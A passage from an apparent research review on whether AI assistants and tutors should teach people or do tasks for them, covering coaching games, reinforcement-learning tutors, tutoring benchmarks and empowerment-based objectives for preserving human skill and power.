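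In their example, the third beach yields 10 cans on average, and the older robot's two beaches yield 9 and 5. But the older robot has seen 6 cans from the better of its beaches and 7 from the worse, so it is about to choose the worse one. If the newer robot goes to the third beach, the pair collects $10 + 5 = 15$ cans on average. If it goes to the 9-can beach instead, there is a better than even chance that the result will lead the older robot to choose that beach too, and the pair collects more than 16 on average.

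A long shared horizon can lead the helper to teach, but it doesn't always. Stone and Kraus found cases where teaching is best with one round left but not with two. Suppose the older robot has seen 3.4 cans from a beach that actually yields 1. If it has one trip left, the helper may do better to give up a little reward and demonstrate another beach, even for a small chance of changing the older robot's mind. With two trips left, the older robot's own next trip will correct the error, so the demonstration is wasted. In one case they solved with 15 rounds to go, teaching was the best choice in fewer than 2% of the situations the program considered. A helper with a shared reward teaches only when the learner wouldn't find out soon enough without help, which seems reasonable.

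Rewarding a teacher for unaided performance doesn't require a non-cooperative game either. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), programs with a common goal learn when to advise each other and what to advise. *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2019) extended this to larger problems. After a round of advice, the system makes a temporary copy of the student, trains it on the student's latest experience, and lets it practise alone. The teacher's reward is the copy's score or, in another version, the improvement over the score before the advice. This is very close to the value of independence, yet the teacher and student are on the same team and share a single team reward. The teacher's separate reward is a way of training it to teach well, and doesn't imply that the two have different goals. Wang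 and colleagues need a simulated pupil because nobody can copy a human one.

### When the learner is only short-sighted

A defender of the Coaching Game could reply that real learners don't plan far ahead, so they ask for help now and regret it later. Whether this is a conflict of interest depends on the kind of short-sightedness.

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) describes a standard model of "present bias", in which people multiply everything in the future by a factor $b$ below 1, on top of ordinary discounting. Suppose a training session with little help gives a pilot a loss of 5, in crashes and frustration, and improves each of her next ten sessions by 1. Ignore ordinary discounting and let $b = 0.4$. On the day, she compares a loss of 5 with a gain of $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ and asks for full help. A week ahead, the loss is also in the future, so she compares $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ with 4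 and chooses the session with little help. A coach that gives little help is then doing what she would have chosen in advance. The disagreement comes from the change in her preferences over the week, so modeling it doesn't require separate rewards for her and the coach.

*Human irrationality* (2021) lists other ways to model a short-sighted person, including one who plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and one who applies a lower discount factor than the environment specifies. The lower discount factor is harder to reconcile with a shared reward. If the pilot values each session at 0.8 of the one before, the ten improvements are worth only about 3.6 to her, so she turns down the hard session today. She would also turn it down if asked in advance, because the delay shrinks its drawbacks and benefits by the same proportion. Players who discount the future differently are maximising different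 totals, even if they agree about what makes a good lap. The pilot could be called mistaken, but she may just care more about enjoying herself now. If so, a coach that steps back is acting on someone else's view of her interests, such as an employer's.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking learners how much help they want in the next session, then comparing the answers with what they ask for when it starts. Wang and colleagues didn't do this, but their questionnaire results are weak evidence against the case where the learner wants as much help as possible. People who had flown with the new coach were less likely than the others to complain that the coach intervened too much, and they were happier with the training overall.

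An assistance game doesn't capture that, in a real conflict, a learner who wants help has a reason to hide her skill. If she flies slowly on the unassisted laps, the coach will conclude that she is a beginner and give her more help on the next three. A coach that expected this would treat slow laps as weaker evidence that she is a beginner.

Training can't prepare the coach for a learner who acts strategically, because the simulated learner's command depends only on what she sees and how skilled she is. She never relies on the coach to correct lazy steering or flies badly to get more help. The conflict that defines the Coaching Game therefore plays no part in the training. The drone study would have been the same if Wang and colleagues had described their model as cooperative, so its results can't show that coaching has to be a non-cooperative game. The project page's description of the model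 as a "dynamic game" is safer.

Separate rewards have a practical advantage. A designer using the shared objective has to estimate how long the assistant will stay and how much the person will do alone afterwards. Wang and colleagues' coach requires neither estimate, but its objective can fail in some ways because it leaves them out.

### Where the objective can go wrong

The value of independence doesn't include how well the person does on the current lap. In the invented example above, the experienced pilot was six times as likely to learn from a failure as from a success, so the coach would gain from every additional crash. This is harmless in a simulator, but if the learner is a trainee surgeon, the failures could harm patients. Wang and colleagues report how often people failed in the tests before and after training, but not how often they failed while being coached.

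*Proximal State Nudging* avoids this by including the task reward in its planning score. Noti and colleagues point out that in an emergency it may be best to work with the abilities a person already has, even if she could learn. A designer could add a weighted term for today's result to the coach's reward, or set a limit on failures. The weight would then determine how much the learner gets to practise. Choosing it sensibly requires an estimate of how much the learner will later do alone, which the designer did not need in the Coaching Game.

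The objective also rewards skill that nobody will use. It measures how well the learner would do if the coach left now, regardless of how likely that is. In the tenant's case, such a coach would leave every letter to her at any withdrawal chance $q$. When $q$ is zero, this lowers the total value of the letters from 19 to 16. That may be right if she values being able to write German, but the coach would do the same if she didn't.

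The objective also doesn't determine which skills matter. In the drone study, Wang and colleagues had the software control thrust and pitch because beginners couldn't have learned all four controls in 40 minutes. They decided what was worth learning in that time before the coach was involved. If the learner had operated all four controls, the value of independence would have counted all of them, however briefly she planned to fly.

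How well the coach teaches depends on how closely real people resemble the simulated learners. A simulated beginner's commands scatter randomly around the correct one, whereas real beginners often repeat the same mistake, such as always turning too late. A little help mainly removes noise when errors are random, but it can't be assumed to do the same for a habitual error, because it hides the consequence that would have corrected the habit. A coach trained only on random errors has no chance to learn this difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated learners may not capture how people learn more complex skills. They designed the system so that other researchers can replace the learner model with a better one, including one fitted to human data.

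The simulated learners also forget nothing between sessions, because their skill changes only after an attempt. A simulated pilot who doesn't fly for six months comes back exactly as good as she was. A coach trained on such learners can help someone acquire a skill, but it isn't rewarded for scheduling refresher practice before the skill fades.

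## Can language-model assistants be made to teach?

To train their drone-racing coach, Wang and colleagues needed a way to vary the help smoothly, a single skill to improve, and regular solo laps to track that skill. Text-based assistants, such as chatbots and coding tools, usually have none of these.

Software can average two steering angles but not two phrases such as "ich will" and "ich möchte", so an assistant that helps with the tenant's letter has to choose between kinds of help, such as a hint, a corrected phrase or a finished letter. The skills are also harder to separate. Z-COACH chose among steering, braking and throttle, but the tenant might ask about a letter, a tax form and a spreadsheet in one evening. Her skill $k$ would need thousands of components, and the assistant might see evidence of some of them only once.

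The biggest obstacle is that nobody measures what a user can do later. If she asks for help with a letter, the conversation ends when she has it, and the assistant never sees whether she writes the next one alone. Developers instead train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* that rating one reply at a time penalises a model for withholding information, or for asking a question that helps only several turns later. In an assistance game, this is like setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. Later rewards would then count for nothing, so even an assistant that expected to disappear tomorrow would have no reason to teach.

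### Explaining the likely mistake

An assistant can teach without holding back the answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues showed this in an experiment reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025, first released in 2024). Participants chose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who is not very active and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

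An ordinary explanation lists the reasons why pilates suits her. A contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The system produces it in four steps:

1. A model based on an expert's rankings picks the exercise to recommend.
2. A second model, based on choices that ordinary people made without help, predicts the most likely wrong answer.
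3. The software compares the two exercises and keeps only the respects in which they differ.
4. GPT-4 turns the result into a short text.

Like an assistance game, the second step needs a model of the human policy $\pi_H$, but the system uses it to infer what the person has probably overlooked rather than what she wants.

The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of the kinds of help below, then five more alone. The table shows the share of the last five questions they got right, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

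| Help with the 14 middle questions | Unaided score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 0.43 |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 0.47 |

People who saw the predicted mistake learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), although the gap was less than half a question on a five-question test. They were about as accurate while they had help (0.56 compared with 0.58). It is less clear that the prediction itself mattered, because the advantage over a random contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

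The comparison with no help is less informative. People without AI got about 30% right in the middle phase and 32% afterwards, so practice alone taught them almost nothing. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI, which probably inflates those groups' results.

The contrastive explanations didn't make people more critical of the AI. Buçinca and colleagues had set it to recommend the wrong exercise in about 29% of cases, and people followed these wrong recommendations 58% of the time, whether the explanation was contrastive or ordinary. A good explanation of a wrong answer can be as persuasive as one of a right answer, so an assistant that teaches this way will also teach people its mistakes.

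The questionnaire results support the worry about ratings. People's sense of competence did not correlate with how much they learned, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less ($r = -0.09$). Training an assistant to make people feel competent or entertained would therefore not make it a better teacher.

### Changing what people ask for

Another approach is to leave every kind of help available and try to influence which kind people choose. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an experiment from August 2026 in which 704 UK residents practised ten fraction problems, then solved six new ones alone. Some practised without AI. The others had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if they explicitly asked.

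After each problem, one group with the assistant also saw feedback on how they had used it and what this meant for their practice, with a suggestion of something to notice about their own understanding. The feedback didn't include advice on how much help to request. Another group earned points, which had no cash value, for relying on the assistant less. A correct answer earned ten points if they had asked for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the answer. Another group received both feedback and points.

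| Group | Problems on which people asked for the answer | Score during practice | Unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Assistant only | 18% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

People who got AI feedback did 11 percentage points better during practice than people without AI, and about equally well afterwards. So the feedback group learned about as much as they would have alone.

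The evidence that feedback helped is modest. In the main comparison, the two groups that had feedback scored about 0.66 on average, and the two that had the assistant without feedback scored about 0.60. Part of that gap comes from the unusually low score of the group that had only points. The effect on test scores is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03), but the 95% interval barely includes zero.

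The feedback also had little harm to prevent, because the assistant on its own didn't significantly lower test scores. Fewer than 40% of people given only the assistant ever asked it for a complete answer, whereas most people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they had used GPT-5 mainly for answers. The paper suggests that having to ask explicitly may have discouraged people. If so, giving guidance by default may protect learning as much as the feedback does, but this experiment can't show that because no group had an assistant that simply gave answers.

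After asking for one answer, people asked for the next one too in 56% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. But the feedback didn't make them better at predicting their test scores or telling which of their answers were right. It seems to have worked more as a reminder than by improving self-knowledge, and people may stop reading a reminder that appears after every task.

The points made people use the assistant less overall. They consulted it on 23% fewer problems than the assistant-only group, and may also have asked for less guidance (p = 0.06), though guidance carried no penalty. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a penalty for handing over tasks moved more people towards high skill. But that model has only one kind of reliance, so it can't represent a penalty that also discourages people from seeking help they would learn from.

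### Training a tutor on the student's next answer

Researchers have also begun to train language models as tutors with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. An obvious reward is whether the student can solve the problem after the lesson. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) used another language model as the student and let it retry the same problem with the conversation still in view. The tutor could score well by stating the answer, so the researchers penalized doing that and had to balance the penalty against the reward for the student's success. When Macina and colleagues tested the trained tutor, it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it was based on.

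Macina and colleagues set a harder exam for the student:

1. The student, a small language model called Llama 3.1 8B, tries a variant of the problem 16 times before the lesson. This gives its starting success rate.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem for up to 22 turns. The tutor has to solve the problem itself.
3. The software replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder.
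4. The student tries the variant 16 more times and can refer only to what it wrote itself.

It is like an exam to which students may bring their own notes but not the teacher's. If $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the student's success rates before and after, the reward for an improvement is

$$\frac{x_1 - x_0}{1 - x_0}$$

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement, so the tutor scores 0.5, less a deduction if it used too many words. A separate language model also reads the conversation to check whether the tutor said something false or gave away the solution. If so, the tutor receives a penalty instead of that score.

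The exam didn't stop the tutor from giving away solutions. The smallest tutor did so in 61% of conversations without the penalty and 31% with it. The student improved by nearly the same amount in both cases (0.23 and 0.25). A solution the student had copied into its notes helped it about as much as one it had worked out itself.

The simulated student has a serious limitation. Its underlying network never changes, so it can learn only what it has written down during the conversation. In the earlier skill formula, its $m$ is close to 1, whereas the Trio experiment suggested a much lower value for people. A reward based on this student can't reflect that difference, so the designers had to decide in advance that giving away solutions was bad.

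Training the largest tutor, which has 27 billion parameters, raised the student's improvement from 0.22 to 0.29. The tutor gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training. On tutoring conversations between human teachers and a simulated student, an automatic scorer rated the tutor's replies above the teacher's in 89% of cases, up from 82% before training. The smallest tutor improved much more on this measure, from 30% to 78%.

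Training also changed how the largest tutor taught. The share of its moves that asked students to justify a step rose from 9% to 22%, though the tutor was not explicitly rewarded for this. But it stopped asking them to work alone. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefits of independent work appear over several problems, while the reward covers only one. Although the tutor was rewarded for students' unaided performance, it never learned to withdraw its help, because the exam came straight after the lesson.

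Good instructions may achieve as much as this training. Macina and colleagues also ran simulated lessons in which an AI judge rated, from 0 to 1, how well each tutor avoided helping too much. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, scored 0.67 with a plain prompt and 0.97 when the prompt included the marking criteria. The specially trained tutor scored 0.76 and 0.86 respectively. So a general-purpose assistant can behave much like a tutor when told what good tutoring looks like, at least as judged by another AI. None of these tests measured whether a person learned.

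### Students based on real people

A tutor trained on a more realistic student might teach people better. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated students from the records of real people playing chess, learning to write English or doing mathematics. They trained each chess simulator first on data from 100 players and then on a single player's record. It predicted that player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was asked to play the same role.

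The simulators' mistakes are realistic, but their response to teaching is largely an assumption. The chess records show which moves people played, not what they would have played after advice. Yang and colleagues had a language model write the advice, then trained the simulators to play the move the advice was meant to lead to. After reading advice on positions they hadn't seen before, the simulators switched to the right move 91% of the time. Yang and colleagues count this as a strength, because a student who ignores advice is no use for training a tutor. But a real beginner may read a good explanation and make the same blunder again, and a tutor's training on these simulators would rarely include such cases.

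Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor as a proof of concept. Its reward depended on how much the simulated player's move improved after the advice. Eight competitive players compared its advice with that of two other tutors:

| Tutor | Advice without misleading errors | Quality of teaching (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
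| Trained with the simulator | 90.5% | 3.31 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the simulator. But only the third tutor's reward also depended on whether its advice described the board correctly and followed the intended teaching style. Rewarding correct descriptions could easily explain the drop in errors.

The exam was also easier than the one Macina and colleagues used. The simulated player reconsidered the same position with the advice in view, so the tutor gained nothing from advice that would help in the next game. A natural next step is to combine the realistic mistakes with an exam on a new position, taken without the tutor's advice.

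*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a system only to choose which problem to give a programming student next. Language models read the student's code to estimate her progress, and a planner treats the choice as a POMDP, which is also what an assistance game reduces to. The researchers tested the system in a randomised trial with students, which hasn't been done for either of the trained tutors. But an assistant at work can't use this method to give people practice, because it doesn't choose which tasks they bring to it.

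### Do assistants teach when people ask them to?

The best-known assistants aren't specialized for tutoring, but people can ask them to act like tutors. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how 25 models respond. In each of 500 simulated requests, a user wants help with a question, usually from a course, without being told the answer. For example, a statistics student wants to understand why a measure of fit gets worse as she adds variables.

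OpenAI's o3 model marked the replies. Each reply started with ten points and could lose seven for stating the answer, five for a method that required no thinking from the user, four for asking no guiding questions, four for leaving out necessary background, and two for each of two other faults. In the statistics example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment with random variables and got full marks. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer directly and got zero.

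Scores averaged 33.5% and ranged from 8.9% for Claude 3 Haiku to 62.0% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Models typically replied with a detailed explanation that ended with the answer the user had asked not to see. Newer models didn't always score higher. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 39.8%, but the two Llama 4 models scored 24.1% and 20.0%. GPT-5 scored 42.9%, but 32.8% when it reasoned before answering.

The scores depend partly on which AI judge assigns them. Two of the judges agreed less about learning than about any of the other five behaviours in the benchmark, although all the judges ranked the models similarly. The newest models tested date from August 2025, so the scores don't describe current assistants. Macina and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that newer models can tutor well when given instructions that describe how, but those results come from a different test and the scores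 aren't comparable.

The benchmark's users ask to be taught, so a model that gives them the answer is failing to follow an instruction. This leaves out the situation that matters most for skill loss, in which the user doesn't ask to be taught. The tenant, for example, asks for a finished letter every month. An assistant could score 100% on the benchmark and still write every letter for her until she forgot her German.

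A test for silent loss of skill would be harder to mark, because nobody can tell from a single request for a letter whether writing it is the wrong response. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a label that would show parents and teachers how well each model promotes learning and agency. To cover this loss, the label would have to reflect what people can do after months of using the model.

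### A finished function or a hint

Suppose someone who works for an online shop has a list of orders and asks a coding assistant for a Python function that finds each customer's most recent one. The assistant could write it:

```python
def latest_orders(orders):
    latest = {}
    for order in orders:
        customer = order["customer"]
        if (customer not in latest
                or order["date"] > latest[customer]["date"]):
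            latest[customer] = order
    return list(latest.values())
```

Or it could give her a hint: "You could go through the list once, keeping the newest order so far for each customer. What could you store the orders in so that you can look them up by customer? When should a new order replace the stored one?"

Suppose the hint makes her task take 20 minutes longer today. If she learns the technique, she saves ten minutes each time she later writes something similar without the assistant, so the hint saves her time overall if she does this more than twice. If there is only a 50% chance that she learns it, she has to do this more than four times for the hint to save time on average. If she will always have the assistant, the hint never saves her any time, though she may have other reasons to want the skill.

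To choose between the two, the assistant would need to know:

- **What she wants.** She may need the result for a meeting in ten minutes, or she may be trying to become a programmer.
- **What she can already do.** An experienced programmer would learn nothing from the hint, and someone who has never used a Python dictionary might not be able to follow it. It is most useful to someone in between, in what Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development.
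- **Which skill matters to her.** If her job is to interpret sales figures, writing the function herself may take time away from the skill she needs.
- **How often she will have to do this alone.** This includes job interviews and exams as well as days when the assistant isn't working.
- **Whether she has to check the code.** If the shop stores dates as text, the function will treat "2/9/2026" as later than "15/9/2026", because it compares the first characters. She can't spot this unless she understands the comparison.
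- **What she will do with a hint.** She may work through it, or paste her request into another chatbot.

The assistant can learn almost none of this from the request itself, since a student and a senior engineer could phrase it identically. It could ask the user which kind of help she wants, which would take her a few seconds to answer. Her answer would be a better guide to her deadline than to her skill, because people often misjudge what they can do alone.

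It could also write the function but leave the condition after `if` for her to fill in. This would take her a minute or two instead of 20, and what she writes would be evidence about her skill. If she checks only whether the customer is new, for example, her function will return each customer's first order in the list. The assistant could then explain that one mistake, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, without having to predict it.

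## Do objectives that protect human power also protect human skill?

An assistant that chooses between a hint and a finished function has to guess what the programmer wants. Some researchers try to avoid the guess by rewarding an assistant for increasing what a person can bring about, whatever she wants. Whether such an assistant also preserves people's skills depends on how its designer measures a person's power.

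### Empowerment and the four buttons

The best-known measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_{1:T} \mid s)} I(a_{1:T};\, s_T \mid s)$$

Here $a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $s_T$ is the state that follows it. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions, so $\mathcal{E}$ is a channel capacity, the most information a noisy channel can carry. If every sequence of actions reliably leads to a different state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. A prisoner whose actions all leave her in the same cell has an empowerment of zero.

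Suppose a person faces four buttons, each of which opens a different room. Her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Someone then picks a room at random and asks her to open it with one press.

| What she knows | Empowerment | Chance of opening the right room |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the buttons | 2 bits | 0.25 |
| Two of the buttons (she guesses between the others) | 2 bits | 0.75 |
| All four buttons | 2 bits | 1 |

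Only the last column changes with her skill. Empowerment depends on the wiring and on which buttons she could press, not on whether she knows the wiring. If she is equally likely to want any room, calculating it from the presses she would actually make also gives the same value in all three cases, because she still presses each button a quarter of the time and each press determines which room opens. But knowing which room she wants gives us 0, 1.5 and 2 bits of information, respectively, about which room she gets.

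An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to repair a broken button but no reason to explain what the buttons do.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", used the measure as an alternative to inferring goals. Their assistant's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

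where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight on the person's empowerment. A robot that controls doors would open any door that lets her reach somewhere new. It would gain nothing from opening a second door to the same place, or one too small for her to get through.

In one simulation, a person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that only an assistant could move. One assistant inferred her goal from two candidate squares. When her true goal was one of the two, she always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When it wasn't, she reached it 55% of the time, and when the assistant treated every square as a candidate, she reached it 50% of the time. She failed when the assistant put a block on her goal square. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence about her goal. With the empowerment-based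 assistant, she always reached her goal but took 4.8 steps on average.

Twenty people then played LunarLander, the landing game that *Proximal State Nudging* also used, with two AI copilots that learned during play. One copilot's reward included a bonus for empowerment. Empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so Du and colleagues roughly approximated it with the variance in where the craft ended up across ten random simulated flights. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with the one that had no bonus (p < 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft, although participants' comments suggest that this gave them less control over the side thrusters.

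The participants practised alone before the experiment but had no solo test afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether they became better pilots. A copilot that steadies the craft could hide a pilot's mistakes, much as shared steering does.

Du and colleagues want an assistant that clears a blocked hallway so that a person can walk down it, rather than one that carries her. Clearing the hallway would keep her in practice at walking. But empowerment doesn't favour clearing the hallway over carrying her, because a robot that carried her wherever she pointed would let her reach at least as many places. In the grid, the assistant left the walking to her because it could only move blocks.

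### An assistant that writes the predictable parts

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding. When a programmer types something that anyone could have predicted, her typing has little influence on how the program turns out. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write such text and to stop where she has a real choice:

1. Take a program from a dataset and cut it at a random point.
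2. Have a language model that sees only the code before the cut estimate how likely the code after it was, token by token. (A token is a word or part of one.)
3. Keep the longest stretch after the cut whose total probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

This requires no ratings from users. The link to empowerment is an inequality. If $x$ is the next token she writes and $y$ is the later text, then

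$$I(x; y) = H(x) - H(x \mid y) \le H(x)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A predictable token can't carry much information about what follows. An unpredictable one may carry a lot without mattering much, like the name of a variable, which reappears throughout a program but makes no difference to what it does.

Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on solutions to 4,138 competitive-programming problems, using solutions written by a language model instead of a human. A language model also played the programmer in the tests, attempting 554 other problems while accepting or rejecting the assistants' suggestions. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with assistants trained by ordinary imitation. The threshold in these simulations was a probability of about 80%.

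They also recruited 18 people, who each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes, in random order. One assistant used Empower with a much looser threshold of about 6%, which a stretch of ten tokens passes if each is about 76% likely. The other was the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
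|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions are statistically significant. Eleven of the 18 people also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. Empower offered people about a third as much text, and most liked it better. This is good evidence that an assistant can be more pleasant to use if it stops sooner, at least on short competition problems.

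### Does predictable work include useful practice?

The study didn't test what people could do alone after using either assistant, so we can only infer the effect on skill. Beginners are a concern because the text a language model can predict may be exactly what they are trying to learn. An experienced programmer gains little from writing another loop over a list, but someone in her first month may need to write dozens. The programmers in the Trio experiment had never used the library, but a model that had seen enough Trio code could predict many of the standard calls. An assistant trained with Empower would tend to write those calls for them.

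The tenant would have the same problem with German. Once she has typed "in der kalt" ("in the cold"), grammar makes the ending "-en" almost certain. The assistant would supply the ending and leave her to choose what to say next. She would practice deciding what to tell her landlord but not using case endings, which she gets wrong.

For an experienced programmer, the effect could be the opposite. If she needs to be good at making design decisions, an assistant that leaves those decisions to her may preserve that skill better than ordinary autocomplete does. Empower also writes less, so even a beginner might get more practice with it than with the untrained model. An experiment could settle this by giving beginners one of the two assistants, or neither, for several weeks and then testing them without an assistant.

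In the theory behind Empower, the entropy $H(x)$ should come from the person's own policy $\pi_H$, but Ellis and colleagues don't know that policy and use a language model in its place. One possible change is to use a model of this particular beginner instead. Its predictions of what she will type next would be less certain where she hasn't yet learned the pattern, so the assistant would stop there and let her try. But the assistant would then offer the least help where she is most likely to get stuck.

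### Power as the ability to reach many goals

A measure reflects skill only if it compares what a person wants with what she gets. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In August 2026, they released a revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which derives the measure's form from a list of desired properties.

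In the 2026 version, a goal $g$ is a set of states that a person might want to reach. Her capability $C_g(s)$ is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise, as long as the situation can still develop, it is

$$C_g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')]$$

This is the discounted probability that she reaches the goal, given a model of how she behaves when she pursues it. Her power adds up her capabilities over all the goals she might have:

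$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The robot needs no belief about which goal she actually has. An exponent $\zeta$ above 1 gives more weight to outcomes she can reach reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$. With this value and no discounting, the person at the buttons has a power of −2 bits if she knows nothing, 1.3 bits if she knows two buttons and 2 bits if she knows all four. The measure therefore rises with her skill. Heitzig and Potham note that empowerment, by contrast, in a sense describes a fully rational person.

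The robot could raise her power from −2 to 2 bits either by teaching her the buttons or by opening whichever room she names. The capabilities are calculated assuming that the robot is present and following its own policy, so they measure what she can do with the robot's help. Even wiring all four buttons to the same room would raise her power from −2 to 0, because one certain outcome counts for more than four equally uncertain ones.

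The 2025 paper analyses a similar choice. A robot can do task A or task B straight away, or let a person choose between them with two buttons, which it can label or leave unlabelled. If the robot chooses the task itself, the person's power is 0 bits. With unlabelled buttons, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. With labelled buttons, her power is 1 bit if she never makes a mistake, and above 0 if she presses the right button more than 71% of the time. If she is less reliable, the robot scores higher by deciding for her.

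### Working around limited ability

Heitzig and Potham also work out how many options such a robot should offer a person. Suppose each option leads to a different outcome, and she is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular other one. More options let her reach more goals but also make mistakes more likely. With $\zeta = 2$, the best number is about $e^{\beta} - 1$, so the robot should offer nine options if $e^{\beta}$ is ten and three if it is four. A robot that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many as it could.

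When each person has the menu that is best for them, the more reliable person has about 1.5 bits of power and the less reliable one about 0.4. Teaching that made the second person as reliable as the first would add roughly one bit, so the measure can reward teaching. But $\beta$ is fixed in this example, and the robot can only shorten the menu.

The other examples treat ability in the same way. If someone gives the wrong command 10% of the time and is fairly patient, the robot asks her to confirm once before it acts. This catches some of her mistakes but doesn't make her less likely to make them. In an example from 2025, a robot opens boxes of switches, most of which have labels that only robots can read. It gives the person the switches whose labels she can read and keeps the rest. The robot can't talk in this example, so it can't teach her to read the other labels.

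### Adding up power over people

For a population, the 2026 paper combines the power $W_h$ of each person $h$ into

$$W_{\text{all}} = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}$$

where a higher $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Take $\xi = 1$ and two people who each have one yes-or-no choice, or 1 bit. The sum is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so $W_{\text{all}}$ is 0. If one of them loses her choice, her term alone becomes 1, the sum stays above 1, and $W_{\text{all}}$ is negative however powerful the other person becomes.

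This would favour teaching the least capable people. If one person knows none of the four buttons and another knows two, teaching the first person one button lowers the sum by 3.25, while teaching the second person both of the buttons she doesn't know lowers it by only 0.15.

Counting everyone's power could also help account for skills that benefit other people. If the tenant's neighbours rely on her for their letters, losing her German lowers their power as well as her own, and an assistant with this objective would count both losses. Heitzig and Potham haven't yet analysed how people affect each other's power.

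### Would such a robot teach?

Both papers suggest that a robot with this objective would teach people useful skills, but they present this as an "intuition" and neither derives nor tests it. The 2026 paper proves that its requirements lead to formulas of this general form and works out what the robot would do in small examples. It leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

The 2025 paper includes a simulation in which a locked door separates a person from her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without being told her goal, which shows that the objective can produce useful help. But the simulated person's behaviour was fixed before the robot's training began, so nothing the robot did could make her more or less capable.

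The framework can accommodate teaching. It allows a person's behaviour to depend on the state, and an appendix to the 2026 paper lets $\beta$ vary between states, which would give the robot a reason to favour states in which the person chooses well. A modeller would have to add the assumption that practice raises $\beta$ and disuse lowers it.

Suppose a modeller does this for the tenant, who might want a firm or a friendly letter, and treats the earlier payoffs as her chance of getting the letter she wants. That chance is 0.95 if the assistant writes to her instructions, 0.8 if she writes and is skilled, and 0.4 if she writes and isn't. For one person, with the remaining parameters set to 1, the assistant's score for each letter is $-1/X$, where $X$ is the sum of her squared capabilities.

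| Who writes | $X$ | Score per letter |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 1.81 | −0.55 |
| The tenant, skilled | 1.28 | −0.78 |
| The tenant, unskilled | 0.32 | −3.13 |

If the assistant never leaves, it still scores highest by writing every letter. With the same discount factor of 0.95, practice becomes the better plan once the chance $q$ that the assistant leaves for good is above about 0.5% per letter. The threshold was 2% when the reward was the quality of the letters. It is lower here because the score heavily penalises leaving someone with very little power.

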